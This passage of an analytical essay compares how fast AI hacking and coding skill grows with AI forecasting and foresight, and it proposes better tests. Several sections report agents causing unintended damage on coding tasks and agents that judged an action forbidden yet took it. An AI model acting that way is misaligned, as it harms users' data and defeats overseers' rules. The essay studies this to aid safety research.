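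Dominus argues that the superforecasters and Cassi AI need no correction, because other people had named them before the analysis. This reasoning holds for the superforecasters, whom the institute chose in advance as a comparison group. It is less convincing for Cassi AI, which the institute named because its system led the leaderboard. Many of the questions behind that ranking also count in Dominus's test, so Cassi AI's lead over the superforecasters is weak evidence that its system is better.

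Systems from several companies reached similar scores, so the rough parity with superforecasters is unlikely to depend on one lucky entry. On a preliminary leaderboard in July, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on dataset questions. These results aren't fully independent, because three of the submissions came from one company and many of the systems probably share underlying models.

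#### Copying the market price

Market questions come with the market's price from ten days before the forecasts are due. Dominus calculated the score a forecaster would get by submitting that price unchanged. In August 2026, this "copier line" was 70.9 on the index, and three quarters of the leaderboard's entries scored no higher.

ForecastBench's own models had a median score of 51.5 without the market price, little better than an uninformed guess, and 68.1 with it. They would have scored higher still by copying the price exactly. So for most entries, a good score on market questions is weak evidence of an ability to forecast independently.

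Cassi AI's system, one of the leaders, scored 76.6, and the superforecasters scored 75.6. Neither could have reached its score just by copying market prices, since even the newer prices from the day the forecasts were due would have scored only 72.3. The superforecasters also had market prices, and some used them. One wrote that a market price of 36% seemed about right.

Cassi AI discloses that its system uses market prices. When the system's forecast differs greatly from the price, a language model reviews the forecast and may change it. In the January version, this step improved the score by nearly 0.01 points, or about seven months of progress at the trend rate. This is not a problem for an organisation that wants accurate forecasts on subjects with active markets, but it can't expect the same accuracy on questions that no market covers.

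Half of the market questions also have prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, which leaves a skilled forecaster little room to improve on them. Forecasters gained most on the market where prices were closest to 50%, so averaging over all questions makes large differences in skill look small.

#### The kinds of questions

Good Judgment also objects that many questions test access to data more than judgement. It cites two market questions, whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Forecasters can answer both using databases of sports results and temperatures. Good Judgment's clients ask about new geopolitical situations for which there is little data, and in its small sample of such work, AI has not matched superforecasters.

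Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test that compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on US interest rate decisions from November 2024 onwards. The AI did about as well as the market, and its explanations showed that it relied heavily on market prices. Before the rate cut in September 2025, superforecasters gave it a 100% chance, the market a little over 90%, and the AI sometimes below 90%. The superforecasters were right, but the differences are small on the Brier scale, where a 90% forecast of something that happens scores 0.01 and a 100% forecast scores 0. It would take many such decisions to establish a real advantage.

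De Neufville, who now works with an AI forecasting company, gives the main argument for the other side. A year after writing that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions, de Neufville argues that human judgement was often a substitute for research that would have taken too long. An AI system can do a week's research in half an hour, and one read election results in Amharic to answer a question about Ethiopia. This explains how a system could become an excellent forecaster without the experience people draw on. It also implies that AI's advantage is largest where there is something to look up.

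ForecastBench and Metaculus have different weaknesses, but on both, the best AI systems were close to strong groups of human forecasters by mid-2026. ForecastBench uses old human forecasts and shows forecasters the market price, while Metaculus uses current professionals whose forecasts the bots can't see. The evidence is good for questions that resolve within months and have a public answer, but much thinner for long-range questions, many of which had not resolved when Good Judgment reviewed the benchmark early that year.

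### Judgement where feedback is slow or absent

A forecaster eventually learns whether an event happened, but someone who chooses between research projects may never learn how the rejected ones would have turned out. METR's November 2026 report, by Kinniment and colleagues, included tasks of this kind, whose answers no program can check.

One task was to design new evaluations, and no model produced a design that METR's staff found useful. In another, which Newsroom America also describes, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Both tasks bear on whether AI could take over AI research, because that research requires deciding what is worth testing and which arguments are sound.

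On the design task, METR rated models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and newer ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar". The models improved, though clearing the bar evidently doesn't make a design useful to METR.

Models' weakness at such tasks doesn't show that their judgement is improving more slowly than their coding. METR's grades are ordinal, so they show the direction of the change but not its size. If designs were scored from 0 to 100 with the bar at 50, "clearly below" could mean 20 or 40, and "borderline above" could mean 52. The gain over the year would then be either 32 or 12 points. For the philosophical arguments, there is only one comparison with people, which shows the models' level but not their rate of improvement.

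Slower growth in foresight is plausible, because developers can't easily train models on tasks whose answers nobody can check quickly. But the evidence on rates is mixed. In METR's original study of time horizons, models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones, but improved at a similar rate on both. METR could still score the messier tasks, so they are only a partial guide to work such as choosing a research direction.

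Measuring a trend properly would require the same people to grade designs from old and new models together, without knowing which model produced which. Otherwise, graders may raise their standards as they get used to better work, which would make progress appear to slow. They should also grade designs by human researchers in the same way. If most of those failed too, the lack of useful AI designs would be much weaker evidence of how far behind the models are. Matt Putz, one of the report's contributors, expects that trends will remain difficult to establish for tasks that are hard to verify.

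The forecasting record can't fill this gap, because AI systems caught up with superforecasters mainly on questions with short deadlines, plenty of data and often a market price. A choice between two untested research ideas has none of these.

### Anticipating the side effects of one's own actions

ForecastBench, Metaculus's tournaments and METR's judgement tasks don't show how AI agents' ability to anticipate the side effects of their actions has changed over time. Skill at forecasting events that the forecast doesn't change, such as elections, may not carry over, because an agent has to predict how a system will respond to its own commands, including parts of the system unrelated to its task.

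Rising success on coding tasks doesn't measure growth in foresight either. An agent can fix a bug and pass every test but delete a colleague's data in the process. If the scoring program checks only the bug, the run counts as a success. OpenAI's records of how often people step in to help its agents also don't measure foresight, because people may intervene when an agent is stuck as well as when it is about to cause damage.

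Even a count of harmful side effects would depend on more than foresight. An agent might foresee the damage and go ahead anyway. Another might avoid damage only because it follows a rule against deleting files. Better software permissions could reduce accidents without any change to the model. Newer agents also take on longer tasks, so they could cause more accidents per task even if their foresight had improved.

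Testers could isolate foresight by asking an agent, before each important action, for the probabilities of specific consequences, such as another program failing or a file changing. They would then carry out the action in a copy of the system and compare the result with the forecast, using Brier scores as they would for forecasts of public events. Part of the test should require the agent to think of consequences unprompted, because being asked about a particular file shows it where to look.

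To measure a growth rate, testers would also have to run several generations of models on the same tasks, with the same tools, permissions and computing budget. A single test would show only how well agents anticipate side effects at one date, so it couldn't show whether this kind of foresight is keeping up with coding or hacking.

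## What comparing cyber and coding trends with foresight trends can and cannot establish

Forecasting is the only kind of foresight with a numerical record long enough to compare with those for hacking and coding. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the 80% time horizon for hacking had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or grown 5.9-fold a year. METR's software results gave a doubling time of 4.2 months, or 7.2-fold growth a year. Over much of the same period, scores near the top of ForecastBench improved from 0.117 to 0.102 in a year. Whether forecasting improved more slowly depends mostly on how we convert those two scores into a rate.

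### One year of progress on several scales

Lower Brier scores are better, so we measure progress in forecasting with a halving time instead of a doubling time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.117, and a preview of Grok 4.20 scored 0.102. Bastani and colleagues put Grok 0.017 points behind the superforecasters, which places the superforecasters at 0.085 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.032 points behind them. We can estimate how long either the score or the gap to the superforecasters takes to halve. Wilson provides another gap, between the best bots and the professional forecasters on Metaculus.

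| Measure | Period | Change | Time to double or halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking, 80% horizon | Late 2024 to February 2026 | 5.9-fold growth a year | 4.7 months |
| ForecastBench, raw score | October 2024 to October 2025 | 0.117 to 0.102 | 61 months |
| ForecastBench, gap to superforecasters | October 2024 to October 2025 | 0.032 to 0.017 | 13 months |
| Metaculus, gap to professionals | Second quarter of 2025 to spring 2026 | 20.03 to 1.25 | about 3 months |

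Hacking grew 13 times as fast as forecasting when we measure forecasting by its raw score, and about three times as fast when we use the gap to superforecasters. Forecasting grew faster than hacking when we use the gap to Metaculus's professionals. The two ForecastBench rows describe the same pair of AI forecasters, so the difference between 61 and 13 months comes entirely from what we subtract before calculating.

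The comparison also depends on the start date. If we measure the Metaculus gap from the third quarter of 2024, when it was 11.3 points, it halved about every six months, which is longer than the doubling time for hacking. On ForecastBench, the gap to superforecasters halved every 17 months between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, but every 34 months between GPT-4.5 and Grok.

xAI gave Grok web search and a Python interpreter and averaged eight of its forecasts, so some of its gain over Claude 3.5 Sonnet may come from elicitation. The superforecasters' score also rose from 0.081 in October 2025 to 0.085 three months later. Using 0.081 to calculate both models' gaps to the superforecasters lengthens the halving time from 13 months to 15.

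Even with perfect inputs, neither ForecastBench figure would be comparable with the doubling time of a time horizon. A time horizon can keep doubling, but a Brier score can't fall below zero, and in practice it can't get close because some outcomes are inherently uncertain. If an event truly has a 70% chance, the best possible forecast still scores 0.21 on average. The raw halving time is calculated as if better forecasters could remove this unavoidable error. Nobody knows how much of the error on ForecastBench is unavoidable. If 0.06 points were unavoidable, the avoidable error would have fallen from 0.057 to 0.042, and its halving time would be 27 months.

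The halving time of AI's gap to superforecasters is a poor measure of progress when the gap is small. Superforecasters aren't a limit on accuracy, and as AI approaches them, the halving time shrinks towards zero, then becomes undefined once AI matches them. A gap of 0.004 points in July 2026 would mean the gap had halved every 4.3 months since October, while a gap of 0.001 would mean every 2.2 months. The Forecasting Research Institute's July tests weren't precise enough to distinguish either gap from zero.

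Progress in hacking would also look slow if researchers measured it by how far models fall short of a fixed target. A model whose time horizon grows from 16 minutes to 2 hours has improved 7.5-fold, but its shortfall from a 12-hour task, the longest in AISI's suite, drops only 15%, from 11.7 hours to 10. The ForecastBench score fell by a similar amount, 13%, in a year.

ForecastBench's own index gives a different halving time. It uses the square root of the error, which takes twice as long to halve as the error itself, so 61 months becomes 121. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* shows that the choice of measure also affects how large a single gap looks. In April 2026, superforecasters led the best AI system on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8 on the index, a difference of 6%. Their Brier scores were 0.039 and 0.059, so the AI system had about 50% more error. Both figures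 are correct, though Good Judgment, which sells superforecasts, stresses the larger one.

### When AI reached the top human groups

Comparing the dates when AI reached a given human level in each field avoids the problem of different units, provided the human groups are comparable. A model first completed an AISI expert-level cyber task in 2025, and by the end of April 2026 the best model solved 71.4% of them. In forecasting, the best bots were statistically indistinguishable from Metaculus's professionals in spring 2026, and several systems were level with superforecasters on ForecastBench in July.

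Whether models became capable at hacking or forecasting first depends on the standard used. If completing one hacking task is enough, models met the standard in 2025, up to a year and a half before the ForecastBench result. If they must solve half of the expert tasks, they met it by April 2026, around the time bots matched people on Metaculus. Neither hacking standard requires a model to outperform the experts, whereas the forecasting results directly compare models' scores with people's.

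The AI systems in the comparison aren't matched either. AISI runs models in a simple scaffold, while the forecasting dates are based on the best purpose-built systems. The choice of system made a large difference in Wilson's summer results, where the top ten bots trailed the professionals by 0.26 points but a team of all 274 bots trailed by 12.08. Testing forecasting with plain models would probably give a later date.

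A fair comparison would select people by the same rule in both fields. Researchers could take the top 2% of regular competitors in hacking contests and in forecasting tournaments, test them again alongside current models, and use each group's median score. They would also need a less skilled group, such as typical competitors, because the date when models reach one group's median can't show how quickly they improved. The hacking results above don't include one.

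### Claims that survive a change of scale

Some claims depend only on the order of each test's scores, while others also depend on the spacing between them.

| Claim | Survives any monotone transformation? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A newer model outscores an older one on the same test | Yes | It needs only the order of two scores |
| AI passed a given group's median by a given date | Yes | The group's score moves along with the models' scores |
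| Hacking reached its chosen threshold before forecasting reached its own | Yes | It compares dates |
| GPT-6 Astra solved the Zero Energy range in every completed run and GPT-5.6 Sol never did | Yes | It counts successes |
| Hacking skill is growing exponentially | No | The logarithm of the same measure grows in a straight line |
| Progress in forecasting is speeding up or slowing down | No | It compares the sizes of two gains |
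| Hacking is growing faster than forecasting | No | It also needs a common unit or two ratio scales |
| The gap between hacking and forecasting is widening | No | It needs a common unit, and differences and ratios can disagree |

A claim that fails this test can still be useful in its own unit. The claim that the length of hacking tasks models can handle doubles every 4.7 months is about hours, which may matter to someone planning defences. It is a claim about skill only if we also assume that equal multiples of time are equal gains in skill. Nguyen and Fithian found that this assumption fails for METR's software tasks between 2 and 30 minutes.

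The claims marked "yes" can still fail when testers change the scoring rule, because a new rule can change the order of the models as well as the spacing between them. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) found such a reversal in forecasts of a simulated world. Models answered two kinds of question about the same quantities, such as the size of a civilisation's treasury many turns later. On yes-or-no questions, models with a higher Epoch Capabilities Index had better Brier scores, with a rank correlation of 0.45. On questions asking for a range of possible values, the more capable models did worse at the longest horizon, with a correlation of −0.42.

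The range forecasts were scored with the continuous ranked probability score, which amounts to adding up Brier scores over every threshold. Suppose a quantity ends at 100, and two forecasters both expected it to exceed 60. They would score equally on a yes-or-no question about 60, even if one thought 300 was about the highest plausible value and the other thought 3,000. The second forecaster would do worse on the continuous score. More capable models made this kind of error because they detected exponential growth and extended it too far. When Merrill and colleagues calculated Brier scores from the same range forecasts, the more capable models looked better again.

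The pattern also appeared in real data on COVID-19 cases, measles, house prices and hyperinflation, though naming the subject removed it for COVID-19. It didn't appear in a control series that grew in a straight line before crashing. These results compare models of different capability and don't measure growth over time. Still, they mean that a claim that newer models forecast better needs to specify the scoring rule and the kind of question. The extreme outcomes that a single threshold misses may matter most for safety.

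### A paired test of the two growth rates

A sound comparison would start with the same models on both measures. The versions would also have to match exactly, because a later version of Claude Mythos Preview completed a cyber range that no model had completed before. Even the closely matching doubling times for hacking and software came from slightly different sets of models.

Testers would give each model the same tools and try several computing budgets for each skill, since extra tokens may help hacking more than forecasting. They would also need tasks that the oldest models sometimes solve and the newest sometimes fail, but AISI's current suite is no longer hard enough for the newest models. Good Judgment points out that developers now know the types of dataset question in ForecastBench and can train for them, so some of the measured growth may come from training for the test.

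All the scores would then go into one regression:

y = a + b·t + c·H + d·(H × t) + u + error

Here y is a model's score on one skill and t is its release date in years. H is 1 for hacking scores and 0 for foresight scores. Foresight scores rise by b a year and hacking scores by b + d, so d is the difference between the two growth rates. Each model has its own u, which captures whatever makes it good or bad at both skills.

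The equation doesn't provide a common unit. One way to get one is to test the same group of novices and the same group of professionals on both skills, and to set the novices' median score to 0 and the professionals' to 1 on each. Then d is measured in novice-to-professional distances per year. This gives the result a definite meaning, though it doesn't make the two distances equal in any deeper sense.

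Researchers should repeat the calculation with percentages, log-odds and the human scale, and with several start dates. If d keeps the same sign throughout, it is fairly safe to claim that one skill is outpacing the other. If the sign changes, the data don't support a general claim about which is faster. Researchers should also vary the assumption that the trend is a straight line in t. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's horizons and got projections similar to METR's exponential up to about July 2026, after which the S-curve levels off. METR's November results, which show some capabilities still growing exponentially, count against that plateau. Even so, two curves that agree for seven years can give very different growth rates at the end of the period.

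#### Why a few models aren't enough

Because there are few frontier models, a real difference in growth rates can be hard to detect. Suppose hacking really outpaces foresight by 0.3 novice-to-professional distances a year, and the difference between a model's two scores typically strays from the trend by 0.3 distances. With eight models released evenly over two years, the 95% margin of error on d, the difference in growth rates, is about 0.40, so a typical estimate couldn't rule out equal growth. With 32 independent models over the same period, the margin is about 0.18, so a typical estimate could.

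It is hard to find 32 independent models because models from the same company share data and training methods. If the 32 were eight groups of four near-copies, the margin would stay close to 0.40. To account for this, Merrill and colleagues repeat their analysis leaving out one company at a time, and also with only one model from each line of releases. A paired test of growth rates should include the same checks.

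#### Data that researchers could pair

Much of the data for this comparison is already public. METR has released results for 26 models on 228 software tasks. Epoch AI lists ForecastBench scores alongside its own benchmarks and calculates a separate index for cybersecurity. Researchers could match models across these sources, although the elicitation would differ between them.

Two benchmarks may have very few models in common. *CivWorldBench* (2026), which tests how well models predict events in a simulated civilisation, compares its scores with outside measures, but could match only four models with ForecastBench's Tournament leaderboard, five with Metaculus's results and eleven with a general capability index. With four models, a random ranking has a one in 24 chance of matching the leaderboard's order exactly.

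The closest thing to a paired dataset comes from *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026), which freezes games of Freeciv, a strategy game modelled on Civilization, at turn 60. Models read a report on the game and forecast what will happen up to 210 turns later. The benchmark then continues the game and scores the forecasts immediately, rather than months later. Thirty models answered 4,655 yes-or-no questions. Their rankings had a correlation of 0.43 with results on ForecastBench's dataset questions and 0.48 with the Epoch Capabilities Index.

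These correlations between rankings provide little evidence about relative speed, and none of the three papers estimates a difference in growth rates. Lee and colleagues' set-up would still suit the paired test, because testers can give every available model the same reports under the same conditions and produce as many questions as they need. They would also need hacking scores for the same models.

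### The argument from unequal growth

People worry about the two growth rates because of an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. AI's destructive skill is growing faster than its foresight.
2. The more destructive skill a system has, the more foresight it needs to act safely.
3. So the shortfall between the foresight it needs and the foresight it has keeps widening.

Even if destructive skill grows faster than foresight, the shortfall in foresight doesn't necessarily widen. Suppose destructive skill rises by 10 units and foresight by 4 on a common scale, and each unit of destructive skill requires 0.3 units of extra foresight. The foresight needed rises by 3 and the foresight available by 4, so the shortfall shrinks. If each unit of skill required 0.5 units of extra foresight, the need would rise by 5 and the shortfall would widen. The shortfall could also widen if destructive skill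 grew more slowly than foresight, provided each unit of skill required enough extra foresight. The outcome depends on how fast the need for foresight grows compared with foresight itself, and nobody has measured the need.

Growth rates also don't show whether a system has enough foresight at any given time. If a system has more foresight than it needs, its foresight could grow more slowly than its cyber and coding skills for years before it becomes dangerous. Another system's foresight could improve every year while the system remains unsafe throughout.

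#### Is destructive skill growing faster than foresight?

How progress in forecasting public events compares with progress in cyber and coding depends on the scale used, as the halving times show. Most of the evidence on agents' foresight about their own actions measures performance at a single date, so it gives little basis for estimating a trend.

Those levels are poor. On *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a set of harmless coding tasks on which an agent can cause unintended damage, frontier agents completed 95.1% of tasks on average but only 37.0% safely. The two figures are unusually easy to compare because they describe the same agents on the same tasks. But they are weak evidence about ordinary work, since the benchmark's designers picked tasks where harm was possible. They also can't show a trend, because the safe completion rate might have been 10% or 50% a year earlier.

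The closest evidence on foresight trends comes from tests of whether models can predict their own success. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, 2025) found that every model tested was overconfident. Newer and larger models were generally no better at distinguishing tasks they would complete from tasks they would fail, although Claude models did improve. This is the best support for the first premise, because it shows general progress without matching progress in one kind of foresight. But the study predates 2026's models, and predicting success differs from predicting damage.

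*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) later found similar weaknesses when agents reviewed their own finished work. A Gemini model gave itself a 77% chance of having succeeded, when the true rate was 22%. Asking the agents to look for bugs tended to produce the best-calibrated estimates, so the overconfidence depends partly on the prompt.

#### Does forecasting skill transfer to an agent's own actions?

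*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that models had no advantage in predicting their own behaviour. When they saw the exact questions they were about to face, their predictions had an average correlation of only 0.24 with what they did. When they were given a record of their past behaviour instead, the correlation was 0.19. An outside model, Claude Sonnet 4, reached 0.28 from the same record.

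A forecasting tournament also supplies the questions, whereas an agent about to run a command has to work out for itself which consequences to consider. Good Judgment reports that AI systems in its trials wrote ambiguous forecasting questions and assumed data existed when it didn't. If this weakness carries over to agents, a system could match superforecasters on ForecastBench and still overlook an obvious side effect of a command.

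Lee and colleagues have begun to test a more relevant kind of forecast. They copy a saved game, change something in it, such as a civilisation's form of government, and play it on while the model predicts what will happen. This tests whether the model understands the effects of an intervention, which benchmarks of real events normally can't do because history can't be rerun. The trials so far cover two interventions and are presented as demonstrations.

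#### Does more destructive skill require more foresight?

The second premise is based on expected damage, which is the probability of an oversight multiplied by the harm it would do. If the possible harm grows tenfold, the probability has to fall to a tenth to keep the expected damage the same. An agent that handles longer tasks also has more steps in which something can go wrong.

Tests of coding agents support the point about longer tasks. In *SABER* (2026), harm came from a series of steps that each looked reasonable in 21.0% of runs on average, and in 37.6% of runs for DeepSeek-R1. An agent that checks only its next command would miss this kind of harm. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, found that models' predictions of safety problems became much less reliable further ahead, and longer tasks require predicting further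 ahead.

But people can reduce how much foresight an agent needs. An agent's misjudgments do less damage if it works on a copy of the data, can't delete files without a backup, has restricted permissions, or needs human approval. The need for foresight therefore depends on how people deploy a system as well as on its destructive skill. *V³AST-Bench* (2026) tested 51 combinations of models and the software around them on 212 risky coding tasks. Agents of similar competence differed widely in how safely they behaved, which suggests that competence alone doesn't determine the size of the shortfall.

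#### Does foresight lead to safe action?

The argument also assumes that an agent with enough foresight would act on it. In several experiments, agents recognised a danger and went ahead anyway. V³AST-Bench reports this behaviour in records of agents' runs, and two other studies examined models' internal workings to see why it happens.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Says Block, Still Acts*, gave three open-weight models scenarios in which a policy forbade an action that was technically possible. The models sometimes judged correctly that the action should be blocked and still preferred it to the alternatives. A simple detector trained on the models' internal states during judgement could still pick up this information when they were choosing an action. Chen and colleagues then altered those internal states. One change pushed the stated verdict strongly towards "block", but its effect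 on the choice of action was only 1% to 4% as large as that of a change aimed directly at the choice. Better judgement may therefore do little to improve behaviour unless training connects the two.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied a small model moving through a grid with walls, a key and a locked door. In three examples, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction but still moved that way. Letting the model reason first brought its actions closer to its estimated beliefs, which suggests that the gap can shrink. Both studies used models well below the frontier, so they show that the gap can occur but not how common it is in the strongest agents.

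Forecasts can go wrong in a similar way. Merrill and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to extend Brazil's price data from the hyperinflation of the late 1980s. The response mentioned that a currency reform could stabilise prices, but the forecast still followed the trend, and its central estimates were about seven million times too high.

Zhao and colleagues directly tested the link between prediction and action by giving agents forecasts of their actions' consequences. In office-style computer tasks, showing the forecasts as advice raised safety scores for two of four models and lowered them for the other two. Blocking any action with a dangerous forecast raised all four models' scores but used about six times as many tokens. In simulated household tasks, blocking lowered the share of tasks completed with confirmed safety for three of the four models.

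Deliberately corrupting the forecasts didn't always remove their benefit, so some of the improvement may come simply from making the agent stop and reconsider. Agents also broke safety rules later in a task even after receiving forecasts that the researchers had verified. A growing shortfall in foresight would therefore be neither necessary nor sufficient for growing danger.

### Whether general progress lifts both skills

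The main argument against the worry is that hacking and foresight both draw on general ability. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks from 2019 to 2025, and the best score on every major benchmark rose over the period. AI forecasting has also improved, from below the public's level to about that of superforecasters in under two years. Hacking also requires some foresight, because a model can't complete a 32-step attack without anticipating how the network will respond to its commands.

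This makes it unlikely that foresight will stay the same while hacking improves. It doesn't establish that the two will grow equally fast, since skills can share a cause and respond to it at different rates. A successful attack also requires only some kinds of foresight, because the attacker has to predict whatever would stop the attack but can ignore damage to everything else. The 95.1% success rate of VeriHarm-Bench's agents shows that they were very good at predicting obstacles, but they were not good enough at predicting other damage, or not inclined enough to use that ability.

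In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and its performance on open-ended tasks. Their evidence includes trials from CRUX, a project that tests agents on long, messy work. Frontier agents attempted open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. Kapoor and colleagues accept that AI has progressed rapidly on verifiable tasks, and they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly.

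Such a divergence is plausible, because models are much easier to train on tasks that software can score. But the rejected papers show only that ability is low, which doesn't establish that the gap is widening. Papers could improve for years and still be rejected. METR's rising grades for designing evaluations suggest that models are also improving at open-ended work, though the grades don't show how fast.

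The distinction also divides foresight differently from the argument about destructive skill. Forecasts of public events can be verified, though only after a delay, so forecasting belongs with hacking and coding. That fits how quickly AI forecasters are approaching the level of superforecasters. Developers can also verify the side effects of an agent's actions in a copy of the system. Choosing a research direction belongs on the other side. If Kapoor and colleagues are right, the widest gap will open between that kind of judgement and everything software can score, while foresight about side effects could improve quickly once developers train for it.

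CRUX plans to repeat its trials regularly with newer models and better scaffolds. If reviewers graded the old and new papers together without knowing which were which, their grades could show whether open-ended research is improving, even if they still reject every paper.
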